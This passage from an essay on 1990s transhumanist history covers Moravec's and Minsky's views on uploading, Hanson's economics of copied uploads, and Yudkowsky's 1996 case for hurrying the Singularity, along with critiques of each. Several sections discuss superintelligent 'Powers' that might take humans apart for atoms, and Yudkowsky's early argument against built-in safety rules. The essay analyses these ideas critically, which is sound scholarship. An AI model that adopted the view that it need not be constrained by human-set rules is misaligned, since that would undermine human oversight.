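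Moravec's claim that people can join the machines by uploading is independent of his claim that machines would be worthy successors to humanity. Someone could accept the first and still be appalled by the thought of machines replacing everyone who doesn't upload, or accept the second and think uploading a delusion. His reasons for the two claims are also in tension. He wanted uploading because he would be sorry to miss the future, but from the standpoint of the very long run it makes no difference whether he misses it. That standpoint proves too much, because if an outcome doesn't matter when the distant future would be the same anyway, then very little that happens to anyone alive now matters either.

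According to *The Extropian Creed*, the cultural critic Mark Dery asked Moravec in 1993 about the social and economic consequences of his robots. Moravec called them "largely irrelevant", because people were going to be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that what mattered in the long run was what was left over. He asked whether it matters now that the dinosaurs are extinct. When Dery said he would not equate failed reptiles with the people on the lowest rungs of society, Moravec replied that he would.

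Ben Goertzel, who reported the exchange in that essay, paraphrased the dinosaur remark and thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, so the exchange may exaggerate how little Moravec cared. But Moravec did hold the underlying position, since he had argued for it in his own essay.

Dery returned to the subject in his book *Escape Velocity*. Clarke (1996), in *Roger Clarke's Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'*, took its theme to be the danger of believing that minds will soon leave the body and the planet, because people who believe this may feel free to use the planet up. A reviewer in the arts magazine RealTime quoted Dery's name for such beliefs, "a theology of the ejector seat". Dery asked what the changes would mean for poor old people in South Central Los Angeles or unemployed school dropouts in the suburbs of Long Island. Clarke complained that Dery raised such questions without answering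 them. In a later essay for Gizmodo, Dery wrote that being poor means being "inescapably embodied".

Dery asked whether ordinary people could afford to upload, and whether anyone may write off those who stay behind. Moravec's prediction about what will be left over in the long run does not answer the second question, which is about how people should treat one another in the meantime.

Moravec (1995) said much more about the meantime in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*. He predicted that as robots took over farming and manufacturing, people would earn their living by amusing one another, and money would accumulate with the robots' owners. He expected the majority to vote for the government to tax robot companies, pay out the proceeds as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". Laws built into the companies' software would make the companies content to obey. He called the result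 the long, comfortable retirement of the original human race.

That is a serious answer about the poor, if voters can keep control of companies far more intelligent than they are. But the pension is only for people who remain human. Moravec thought uploaded people with unlimited powers would be too dangerous to have on Earth, so anyone who wanted major enhancement would have to leave. They would give up the vote, the pension and police protection in exchange for a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. He said voters might let a person leave one copy behind, psychologically modified to prefer staying.

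Moravec thought that entities in space that failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might be the routine fate of people who left Earth late. An uploaded human would need a simulated body to stay sane, and would move among the native artificial intelligences as clumsily as a deep-sea diver among dolphins. To compete, it would have to replace its mental processes one by one with programs bought from the AIs, until it was an AI itself.

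By 1995, Moravec's two claims had almost become one. He thought people could join the machines but would have to stop being human to last among them. Those who stayed on Earth would not escape for ever either, since he expected the expanding civilisation to absorb the planet eventually, perhaps continuing its inhabitants as a simulation.

### Minsky's children

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought similar ideas to a much larger readership with *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article in the October issue of *Scientific American*. Minsky (1994) began by noting that medicine had not extended the longest human lives. Average life expectancy had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to 75, but survival still fell sharply near 115. He thought brains had limits too. Experiments suggested that people cannot learn and retain more than about two bits a second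 for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a century would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

Minsky's remedy was to replace the brain part by part using nanotechnology. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could build a device with a trillion components in about seventeen minutes. Such a brain might think a million times faster than a human one, so half a minute would seem like a year.

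Minsky also argued that a copy would not need every detail. He reasoned that each system in an organism has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside the smaller systems it depends on, because brains would not work otherwise. A copy would need only to reproduce the effects that each part has on other parts. This supports Moravec's premise that a good enough simulation is possible, although nobody knew which effects mattered. It does not support Moravec's claim about survival, and Minsky did not discuss the case in which the original is still alive.

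Marvin Minsky dismissed philosophers who argued that machines must lack some vital spark, because he thought they all assumed what they set out to prove. He also saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace people, because he rejected the division into "us" and "them". He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

The phrase is appealing, but it blurs the difference between Moravec's claims. A machine made by replacing a person's brain bit by bit has that person's memories and some claim to be that person, whereas a robot that engineers design from scratch has nobody's memories. Calling the robot a child may be a good reason to wish it well, but parents do not survive in their children, and few would agree to die early to make room for them.

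Minsky tried his ideas out on several audiences before he wrote the article. He was amazed that at least three-quarters of the people he asked seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They worried about boredom and outliving their friends. His scientist friends mostly had no such worries and said that they could use many centuries. The polls were informal, but they suggested that the public would be hard to reassure with uploading. Yudkowsky hoped to do so in 1996, when the subscriber Kennita Watson objected.

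### What copying would do to wages

Moravec and Minsky wrote mainly about what uploading would do for the person who uploads. Robin Hanson asked what would happen to everybody once uploads could be copied. His essay appeared in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, after discussions on the Extropians' list. He thanked Moravec, Finney, More and Vinge, among others, for comments.

Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing intelligence from scratch was among the hardest problems people would ever face. If so, computers as powerful as a brain would arrive long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Uploading might avoid this problem. Programmers can move, or "port", a program to a new kind of machine without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who understood single cells or synapses might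 copy a brain without knowing how it produced thoughts.

This is a reason to take seriously the idea that uploads would come before AI, but not to be confident of it. Uploading needs a scanner that can take apart and record a whole brain, and AI doesn't need one. Researchers who learned enough about neurons to model them all might also get ideas for building an AI that didn't copy anyone's brain. Hanson claimed only that uploads might come first, and worked out what would follow if they did.

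In his example, somebody offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has uploaded. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start without them. If she doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, she might agree as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy would not need a childhood or law school. It would not need savings either, because a lender could pay for its computer and collect from its wages.

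As long as wages are above the lowest income she would accept for a copy, she has the same reason to make another. Each new copy competes with all the existing lawyers, so copying lowers the wage and continues until the wage reaches her minimum. Most uploads might refuse to take part, but a few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep their wages up.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and clients spend a fixed $100 million a year on contract law, however many lawyers share it. One lawyer uploads. A copy of her costs $6,000 a year in electricity, repairs and space, plus $8,000 a year in loan repayments for its hardware. She thinks life as a copy would be worth living with another $6,000 a year to spend, so she agrees to copies as long as each can earn at least $20,000 a year.

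Copying stops when there are 5,000 lawyers earning $20,000 each. If no human lawyer will work for that, all 5,000 are copies of the same woman. Then a second lawyer uploads who is content with $1,000 a year beyond her costs. Her copies will work for $15,000, and they take over the profession, which now employs about 6,700. No upload can keep working for less than the $14,000 a year needed to pay for and run it, however little else it wants. If cheaper hardware and power halve that cost, the lowest sustainable wage halves too.

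Hanson expected the cost of running an upload to become very low. He calculated that an upload with a molecular-scale computer for a brain could fit into a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, think and move about 260 times faster than a person, and use about 16 watts. Billions of these uploads might live and work in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling.

He thought several things would slow the fall in wages. Many jobs require a body, so cleaners would be safe for longer than programmers. Copies of one person would think alike, which would be a handicap in creative work, though people hiring a contract lawyer might prefer a known product. New workers in most trades also have to learn from colleagues, who at first would be ordinary humans working at ordinary speed. Even trades in which no upload had experience would not be safe, because a copy could borrow money to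 train for any job that paid enough.

Hanson's argument about wages does not depend on whether Moravec was right about survival. Hanson granted that some people would doubt that a brain model felt anything, but the model would have to act as if it did. Wages would fall even if the copy objection were correct and everyone who uploaded died on the operating table, because employers need only the work.

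### Who would gain

Hanson did not regard his forecast as bad news. He compared an upload who makes many copies, and accepts a lower income for each, to parents who prefer the expense of children to a rich life without them. He also expected total wealth to rise. In the invented example, clients get almost seven times as much legal work for the same money. Ordinary people could benefit if they owned property, stock, or part of the companies that lent to uploads. He thought they might stop working and still keep getting richer.

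But the lawyers in the example have lost $100 million a year between them. If they owned every loan to the 6,700 copies, they would collect about $54 million a year, some of which would only repay the price of the hardware. They would have to make up the rest from cheaper goods or from investments elsewhere in the economy. Someone who had lived on wages and owned nothing would get no income from the change. Hanson knew this and advised readers to diversify their assets and look for ways to sell a share of their future earnings. If that failed, he preferred a tax on uploads and copies to a ban, with the proceeds going to those who lost out. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

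His economics therefore answers Dery's question. People with capital could do very well whether or not they uploaded, but those without it would have to compete with workers who could live on almost nothing.

The uploads would also change. As wages fell, only those who valued life even when it was hard would keep making copies, and lenders would seek them out because they were the most likely to repay. Soon most uploads would descend from the few original volunteers with the most extreme values. Hanson expected them to do without "frills" that brought no long-term return, but not to be as poor as possible, since misery might make them less productive.

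Their attitude to death would probably change too. A copy might take on a risky project, run out of money and face eviction from its brain. Many people would refuse such a gamble. Others might regard the loss of one copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since other copies would live on. Hanson expected the second group to take over. Their view is close to Moravec's view of identity, and it would spread whether or not it was true, because people who believed it would make more copies.

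Hanson saw worse dangers for individuals. A thief who stole one copy of a mind could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Employers might also use drugs or torture to change an upload's values, restarting from the same saved state until something worked. He did not advocate this, but thought somebody would do it if it was effective.

This makes uploading much less attractive than it looked in *Mind Children*. Moravec's patient turns up the speed control and enjoys the extra time. Hanson's uploads have extra time too, but they have bills to pay and most of them spend their days working. Hanson did leave room for something like Moravec's hope, since a person could upload, refuse to be copied and become "effectively immortal", but that person would need an income. At an assumed interest rate of 5 per cent, it would take $280,000 to cover the example's $14,000 a year for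 ever, before any spending on pleasure. People who could not raise the money would have to compete for jobs with copies willing to work for almost nothing.

The bleakest part of Hanson's forecast, that wages would fall to the cost of running a copy, depends on unrestricted copying. Wages could stay higher if governments enforced a limit on copies, but Hanson doubted that they could enforce one. Like Vinge, he expected that if one country banned the work, another would do it, and he thought people might make copies in secret even under a world government.

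Hanson also played down the risk that uploads would rebel. He pointed out that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because they are not organised as a group and have tall friends. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property or banishing them to space, as Moravec proposed a year later. The comparison is not very reassuring, because short people have little in common except their height, while a million copies of one lawyer would have the same memories up to the moment of copying. Hanson himself expected some families of copies to be very loyal.

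Hanson concluded that people should try to speed up uploading. He argued that computers would keep improving while politicians delayed it, so the first uploads after a long delay would be cheaper to copy and faster from the start. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job before anybody else had a chance. A delayed transition would also be more sudden, and so more likely to cause wars and unrest. In a footnote he wrote that delaying nanotechnology, by contrast, would probably make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up.

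## 1996: The case for acceleration

Hanson wanted uploading to come soon so that the change would be less sudden and fewer people would lose out. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity itself to come as soon as possible, and his main reason was moral. He believed that minds greater than human would find out what life is for.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled coming to the idea through a library copy of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, where he read on page 47 that history would reach a place where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web.

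In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the Extropians' list on 18 November as "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". He meant the essay to force readers to see that they could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

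No complete copy of the essay from 1996 seems to survive. A reader commenting on the *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find nothing earlier than a version updated in 2000. Yudkowsky later added links to the Singularity Institute, which he and others founded in 2000, and he was still revising the essay in 2001. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* is dated 27 May of that year. The best evidence for the original wording is therefore his 1996 posts to the list, which include a short version of his argument about speed and two long passages about intelligence quoted from the essay.

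### The four-year series

The short form of the argument was already on the list the day before the announcement, when Hanson quoted it and objected to it. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves programs, Yudkowsky reasoned, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. It would therefore reach infinity four years after the machines equalled human researchers.

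The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the two years' work after that in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings the machines are 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4/2ⁿ years remain. Ten doublings make them about a thousand times as fast, with a day and a half to go. Twenty make them about a million times as fast, with two minutes to go and the next doubling due in one minute. The four-year total assumes that the researchers move to faster hardware only when a doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, they would reach infinite speed after about 2.9 years.

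Yudkowsky later put the intervals into the essay. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a passage that counts down from two years to a month and a half, followed by the word "Singularity". The passage gives the date as 2021, and Yudkowsky adds that he would like to do it sooner.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made a similar calculation in 1985. He considered what would happen if machines joined the community of computer scientists and sped up its work. He too found that progress could become infinite at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point".

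### What the series assumes

Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that power would double every two subjective years.

The second objection greatly changes the arithmetic. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, because researchers make the easy improvements first, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes 1.9 times as much thought as the last, the total is forty years. If it takes twice as much, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed. Doublings then continue to arrive every two years, as they did when the researchers were human, so there is no Singularity in the mathematical sense.

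Moravec explored the same question with differential equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, and varied how much power each addition to knowledge would bring. Yudkowsky's series corresponds to the case where power grows exponentially with knowledge. Moravec found that much weaker assumptions still led to infinity in a finite time, and that growth became an ordinary exponential only when power grew in proportion to knowledge. The argument can therefore hold even if further progress becomes considerably harder.

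The argument is much weaker if there is a delay that thinking faster does not shorten. Suppose that building and testing the new machines takes three months of the first two-year doubling, and three months of every doubling after that. Four years after the start, the machines would be eight times as fast, not infinitely fast. Doublings would eventually take little more than three months each, which is still extraordinary, but never less. In Yudkowsky's version, engineers design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in a minute, and shortly afterwards in a second.

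Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, rejected even the starting point. He thought computers had already entered a "saturation zone". He expected one jump when machines with many processors became common, then a physical limit on printing chips, and then a wait for nanotechnology. Memory was hardly getting faster, and software used up whatever the hardware gained. Two generations earlier, his home computer had started in about a second. Leitl announced the end of the trend too early, since processors kept improving for many years. But he was right that the speed of a chip is a poor measure of how much useful work people get out of it.

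In his reply of 30 November to Yudkowsky's outline for a public letter, Hal Finney objected that engineers already used computers to design computers, so the feedback Yudkowsky expected in the future had been running for years. Finney thought this feedback was the reason progress was exponential at all. If so, the two-year doubling time already reflected help from computers as well as human thought. Each doubling may have been harder than the last, with better tools making up the difference, and a series that assumes constant difficulty would then be too optimistic.

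Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection years later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He guessed that giving chip engineers far better computers might cut a doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing power was not what held up their research. On this view, the old feedback was weak, and much stronger feedback would begin when the engineers themselves ran on the chips. That reply is reasonable if the engineers' own thinking limits their progress, but faster engineers would not help much either if the limit is factories, money or experiments.

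In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) allowed that self-improvement might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at a level unimaginably far above human intelligence. He was willing to call any of these a Singularity.

Finney also pointed out that the people taking part would not notice any acceleration. If everybody thinks and lives ten times as fast, ten times as much happens in each calendar year, but progress feels no faster. In Yudkowsky's series, every doubling takes the researchers two years of their own time, and there are infinitely many doublings, so they would live through an endless history at the pace of the 1990s. Only somebody still running at the old speed would see it all happen within four years.

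This makes the change no less important for those left outside, but it means the series on its own yields only what Vinge had called weakly superhuman minds, which are like people but faster. Yudkowsky wanted minds that people could not comprehend, so he had to explain what being smarter would mean.

### Smartness and the Perceptual Transcend

On 3 December, Yudkowsky quoted from the essay in a thread by then titled "Singularity-worship". Smartness, he wrote, is the measure of what somebody sees as obvious, what they can see as obvious in retrospect, what they can invent, and what they can comprehend.

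He explained these in terms of "semantic primitives", ideas that a mind grasps whole without building them from simpler ones. A mind combines its primitives into structures. The ways the primitives can fit together determine what it can comprehend, and its skill at manipulating the structures determines what it can invent. Inventing is harder than comprehending, and he compared the difference to the one in computer science between solving a problem and checking a solution. Most people can check a completed crossword much faster than they can solve one.

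In a "Perceptual Transcend", the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Everything that was comprehensible becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything that somebody could have invented becomes obvious. Learning to read is a small human example (not one of Yudkowsky's). A child who starts by putting words together from their letters learns to see each word at once and can then attend to the sentence. Yudkowsky imagined that a mind one Perceptual Transcend from now would grasp all of human knowledge in a single flash, as people take in a picture.

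He thought this would be fairly easy to engineer, given "a hell of a lot of computing power" to make the old structures automatic. He was less sure that a mind could then invent a new kind of structure on top of them. Even if it couldn't, he thought that building structures of the old kind out of the new primitives would be enough to make a Power. In the worst case, all progress would become automatic, with no conscious creativity, and people could always go back to being mortal. He did not explain who would make that decision, or how they could make it without conscious creativity.

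Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented Perceptual Transcends in about thirty seconds and trusted the Powers to find something better. The idea answers Hanson's first objection in outline by describing how computing power might turn into smartness, but it isn't evidence that this would happen. Nobody in 1996 could write a program with human ideas as its structures, let alone one that turned them into primitives.

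The evidence Yudkowsky did offer was personal. The day before, he had written that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* showed him how hard it was to comprehend the work of somebody smarter, because he was still discovering things in it years later. He had also once spent days on a program that kept crashing, at a time when he felt his creative abilities had switched off. After they returned, he fixed it in about fifteen minutes and doubled its speed. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. Both stories compare human minds, or one mind at different times. They make it plausible that a better mind would work much faster, but they can't show that the differences continue far beyond the human range.

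### Sullivan's reply

Damien Sullivan, who posted under the name Twirlip of Greymist, thought that comprehension might have a ceiling and that people might already have reached it. His illustration also came from Hofstadter's book, which describes a simple programming language called BlooP, in which every loop must have a limit fixed in advance. A second language, FlooP, allows loops without a limit and can express any calculation that any computer can perform. One can imagine a third, more powerful language, GlooP, but as far as anybody knows it could not compute anything that FlooP can't.

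Sullivan suggested that Yudkowsky was like BlooP admiring FlooP and concluding that there must be a GlooP. He was thinking of a result from the theory of computation, that a universal Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) can imitate every other computer if it has enough time and memory. If human minds, or some of them, are universal in this sense, then a Power would find far more things obvious and invent far more than people could, but people could in theory understand its inventions.

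Sullivan did not claim to know that this was right, and he was happy to keep the word "Singularity" for rapid and unforeseeable change. If somebody turned the whole Earth into gray goo, organised the goo into a new brain, and used it to solve a difficult game of FreeCell, he would still call that a Singularity, even though he could comprehend it.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains could only simulate a Power's primitives "through billions of years of labor", so universality was irrelevant in practice. Sullivan answered on 9 December that this conceded his point. A dog's mind could run for a billion years and never have a human thought, whereas Yudkowsky had agreed that people could, very slowly, do what a Power does. Vinge's fast-dog argument had assumed that people are to Powers as dogs are to people. Sullivan suggested that there might be only one such gap, the one between dogs and people,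 and that people had already crossed it.

This argument is incomplete, because a person could simulate a mind without understanding it. A clerk with unlimited paper could work through every step of a program for a billion years and never learn what it was for. Universality shows only that a person could carry out the steps. The person could comprehend the result only if somebody could summarise it in ideas a human can grasp, and the theory of computation doesn't settle whether that is possible.

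Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the practical question, since nobody has a billion years. But he had claimed "utter incomprehensibility", and the position he defended against Sullivan was closer to extreme slowness.

### Why the Powers would be ethical

Yudkowsky told people to hurry towards minds that he said they could not comprehend. That makes sense only if he knew something reassuring about those minds, and he thought he did. "The Powers will be ethical," Yudkowsky wrote on 22 November. The fuller argument, in his post of 3 December, runs roughly as follows:

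1. A mind acts on goals, and most goals serve other goals. Somebody crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue in order to stop an itch.
2. It pays to ask whether a goal has a justification, because somebody who already has a tissue need not cross the room. A mind one Perceptual Transcend beyond the human level would question all its goals automatically.
3. In people, the chain of justifications ends with goals that come from evolution or from upbringing. Evolution simply manufactured its goals and gave no justification for them.
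4. A mind that questions everything will therefore form the idea of a goal that justifies itself and depends on no other. This is the Meaning of Life, and Yudkowsky compared it to a First Cause.
5. Such a goal would be the same for every observer. Even if it turned out to be a private experience such as pleasure, the reason for valuing pleasure would apply to everybody's.
6. If the Meaning can override the goals that a mind started with, the mind will act on it, and so will be ethical.

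A mind that had formed the idea but not found the answer would search for it as an interim goal. Yudkowsky had done this himself and expected a Power to reason the same way.

He used "morality" for instincts left over from evolution, such as self-righteousness and the struggle for status, and expected any Power to erase them. He thought Powers would not even keep the urge to survive. They would share one obvious ethical system, so they would have nothing to fight about. If human life had any true meaning, they would know it instantly, and would upload and upgrade everybody.

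### Why the argument implies hurry

In his post of 2 December, Yudkowsky divided problems into two classes. Intelligence amplification, nanotechnology, AI and the nature of consciousness were "pre-Singularity" problems, which people had to solve. Whether the Singularity was a good thing, whether the Powers would be ethical and whether anybody could revive the frozen dead were "post-Singularity" problems. People needed to answer those only as far as the answers affected what to do now. For that purpose, he answered "Almost certainly", "of course" and "consider the alternative".

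His critics had complained that the Singularity could become a cult and make people passive. He replied that he wanted to make transhumans as soon as possible and let them handle everything else, and asked how that could lead to inactivity. He had published "Algernon's Law", a guide to enhancing human intelligence, on the same day as the essay. In 1996 he put enhancement ahead of AI because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. The plan would keep people busy creating greater minds, which fairly answers the charge of passivity, but it includes hardly any work on what those minds will want.

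That division of labour depends on the moral argument that sufficiently intelligent minds become ethical by thinking, which would leave people nothing to prepare. If that argument is wrong, those minds' motives are the most urgent problem before the Singularity, since people can influence them only beforehand and hurrying leaves less time to do so. Yudkowsky went further and argued that precautions could do harm. He warned against building in rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because a rule that resisted the Meaning of Life might backfire "in a major, major way".

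Even if we accept all six steps, the case for speed is incomplete. A meaning that is the same for every observer is presumably also the same in every century, so a search that ended in 2100 would find the same answer as one that ended in 2010. Hurrying needs another justification, such as the people who would die in the meantime or the risk that a disaster would end the search. Yudkowsky later relied mainly on the risk of disaster, specifically a war fought with nanotechnology.

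Finney had made the more basic objection that if nobody can understand life beyond the Singularity, nobody can know that it will be more meaningful. He wrote that maybe it would be, but maybe not. Yudkowsky argued against other people's speculation about Powers on the grounds that Powers are incomprehensible, but then confidently predicted their ethics himself.

### "I care"

Sullivan attacked the fifth step by arguing that value is always value to somebody. He valued his own life almost infinitely and the lives of a million strangers rather less, and he supposed that each of the strangers did the same. The arrival of Powers would not change how much he valued his life, but they might value it only as he valued a chicken's: "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me."

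Sullivan also thought the Meaning of Life might not exist. Yudkowsky had argued that a self-justifying goal would be independent of any observer, just as a First Cause would be independent of everything else. That argument describes what such a goal would be like if one existed. Sullivan expected no answer to the question of a First Cause or of life's meaning. In his view, the universe exists, and life lives and breeds. He also asked how Yudkowsky, without knowing what the Meaning was, could be sure that a Power would be ethical after finding it. A Power might conclude that the Meaning required something horrible for people.

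Yudkowsky had accepted that possibility. If human lives had no objective meaning, he had written, "I - ethically speaking - don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms." Sullivan replied, "I care." Yudkowsky believed that human lives did have meaning. He said this belief was "not all faith", but he had not published his other reasons.

This argument is stronger than it looks, because Yudkowsky's case requires that a mind will give up a goal if it questions the goal and finds no ultimate justification for it. Sullivan had questioned his wish to go on living, expected to find no ultimate justification, and kept the wish. Even if a smarter mind would be more consistent, consistency requires it to give up an unjustified goal only if it already wants its goals to be justified, and that want is no more justified than its others. A Power might see that its designers had given it all its goals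 and keep pursuing them.

Hara Ra, a subscriber from Santa Cruz, added on 28 December that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology. This is a weak refutation, because a claim can sound religious and still be true, but the comparison fits the argument closely. The First Cause comes from a traditional proof of God's existence, and critics of that proof have long pointed out that a first cause need not be good. Hara Ra was replying to a passage in which Yudkowsky admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers without ethics. Yudkowsky wrote there that whether a Power would obey the ethics it had worked out depended on how far it could redesign itself. So a brilliant Power could still be stuck with its original goals.

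By September 1998 Yudkowsky thought he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethical Powers would leave people alive, since simple efficiency might require taking them apart. He did not conclude that anybody should slow down. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was much the same whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0 or 90 per cent. He argued that every generation before his had died, that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that it might not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater.

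*Singularity Analysis*, from the same year, explains Yudkowsky's calm. He gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless, in which case a superintelligence would work this out and stop acting. But he thought this possibility should not affect how people spend their efforts, because if nothing matters, it makes no difference what anybody does, so one may as well plan for the case in which something does. This argument works only for people who would stop caring about anything if they learned that life had no objective meaning. Somebody like Sullivan would still want people to survive in a world without objective meaning, and hurrying could destroy everything he values there. Yudkowsky eventually gave up the premise that intelligence brings good behaviour, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as something that designers would have to build.

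## 1996: An outline for persuading the public

On 30 November 1996, twelve days after announcing "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky asked the Extropians to help him explain the Singularity to people who had never heard of it. Another subscriber had just urged the list to spread its ideas like a brushfire, starting with the people best able to pass them on. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Extropian Form Letter*, proposed an outline that any member could turn into an article, letter or pamphlet, so that the same case would appear in several places with different slants. He posted a first version and asked for help with it because he could write paragraphs but had trouble ordering them.

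Yudkowsky wanted to spread the idea of the Singularity without the rest of the Extropians' beliefs. List members used the word "meme" for an idea that spreads from mind to mind. He expected a small, memorable meme to spread faster than a whole culture. Later that evening he asked writers to avoid the word "Extropian" unless they had to use it, and to leave out individualism, since nobody needs to be an individualist to understand the Singularity.

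Yudkowsky proposed the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". The end of history would grab attention, and the date would make the matter seem urgent. The condition would distinguish the forecast from religious prophecies, which appeal only to people of one faith, and from "tired doomsday memes" such as the greenhouse effect. It also made the forecast hard to disprove, because if history continued after 2025, the explanation could be that people had not been smart enough. When Finney questioned the date, Yudkowsky replied that the changes might quite possibly come even sooner, before the turn of the century.

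### The fifteen points

About five hours after posting the outline, Yudkowsky explained what each point was for:

1. Computers double in power every two subjective years. He thought this was the easiest argument to understand, and it would catch the reader's attention.
2. Recursive intelligence amplification, in which improved minds improve themselves further. He considered this easy too.
3. A definition of "Singularity". A snappy name and a simple definition help an idea to spread.
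4. Whether the Singularity is a good thing, and the names of the factions. Readers would want to know at once how it would affect them.
5. The doomsday faction.
6. The uploading faction.
7. An introduction to nanotechnology, which might be the best way to convey how great the upheaval would be.
8. The nearness of nanotechnology, because people pay more attention to short-term threats and goals.
9. Nanotechnology replaces the economy. This would show readers that human society was going to be replaced, where a bare statement might not convince them.
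10. The gray goo problem. Readers had a right to know about it, and a threat to the planet would hold their attention, though less well after so many false alarms.
11. Intelligence amplification, which was essential but hard to convey.
12. The runaway feedback of intelligence amplification, which was hard to convey for the same reason.
13. The replacement of human society, or the "End of History", to make clear that this was no minor idea.
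14. The Singularity as an Interim Meaning of Life.
15. A summary: history is about to end. This was the form in which he wanted the idea to spread.

Yudkowsky had a philosophical argument for the Interim Meaning of Life, but in his note on the outline's fourteenth point he justified including it by its effect on memory. He wrote that an idea stays in the mind better if ideas already there come to depend on it.

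Finney, the first to reply, called the outline a plausible "big picture" of human history but doubted many of its details. He also said that uploading research might expose conscious minds to painful or horrifying experiences, and that ethical concern about this might slow the research. A letter that used uploading to reassure people would eventually have had to address this problem.

Yudkowsky answered "thanks, but no thanks". He wanted criticism of the order of the points and the choice of ideas, not a discussion of whether the ideas were right. He thought Finney's objections were too sophisticated for an introduction because they assumed that readers already understood the subject. That is reasonable for Finney's point about group minds, but a newcomer could also ask why history should end in 2025. Yudkowsky had also ended his first message with five questions for the list, including what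 objections the letter *must* counter, and Finney had given him several.

### The two factions

Yudkowsky put the doomsday faction first because he thought most people would instinctively expect doom. He noted that this "could be true", and that a possible threat would catch the reader's attention. He put the uploading faction next to defuse that instinct and make the Singularity attractive. He wanted readers to be calm partly because, he wrote, "We don't want federal bans on nanotech."

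Uploading may reassure readers who fear being left behind by greater minds, because it offers a way to join them, but it doesn't help readers who fear that self-copying machines will eat the planet. The outline raises that second fear four points later, just after the claim that nanotechnology is close. A voter who had read that far would have a strong reason to ask for a ban, and the remaining five points, which announce the end of human society, would be unlikely to change the voter's mind.

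Yudkowsky's note that doomsday "could be true" is also hard to reconcile with what he told the list that week. On 3 December he wrote that the Powers would be ethical and "won't knock us off". He may have meant only that he couldn't rule doomsday out. Or he may have had a different disaster in mind. On 2 December, explaining why people should work on enhancing intelligence first, he wrote that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into gray goo. On that reading, he feared what people would do with nanotechnology before any Power existed to stop them. Either way, he gave doomsday its place in the outline because it would hold the reader's attention.

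He named only these two factions. He was one of the people who wanted to hurry the Singularity, but he presented their view near the end as the meaning of life, not as the position of a faction. He left out people who thought the Singularity was unpredictable or overstated, although Finney would soon make that case. A newcomer would have concluded that everybody who had studied the matter expected a Singularity and disagreed only about whether it would kill people or let them join it.

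Yudkowsky also named no members of either faction, and neither had a leader or an organisation. "Faction" was his label for an attitude he expected readers to recognise. The outline is good evidence of how he wanted to present the disagreement to strangers, but weak evidence that the Extropians had divided themselves into two parties.

### Watson's objections

Kennita Watson was a technical writer and long-standing Libertarian Party member who had stood for office several times, so she had some practice at promoting unpopular ideas. Shortly after midnight she went through the outline almost point by point. Unlike Finney, she mostly did what Yudkowsky had asked and judged how each part would strike a reader.

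The end of history repelled her, and she sarcastically called it "Thrillsville." She might want some of it if he could show her the beginning of a new and better history, but she was in no hurry to reach the Singularity as he described it. She thought people would need to hear how it would enrich their lives, and that a slogan about the end would get lost among the street-corner prophets of the approaching millennium.

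Uploading didn't impress her either. She was already an Extropian and wanted to live for ever, but she liked having a body. Yudkowsky was relying on uploading to calm people who had never thought about these ideas, and it had failed to appeal even to a reader as sympathetic as she was. Two years earlier, Minsky's informal polls about long life had found a similar lack of enthusiasm.

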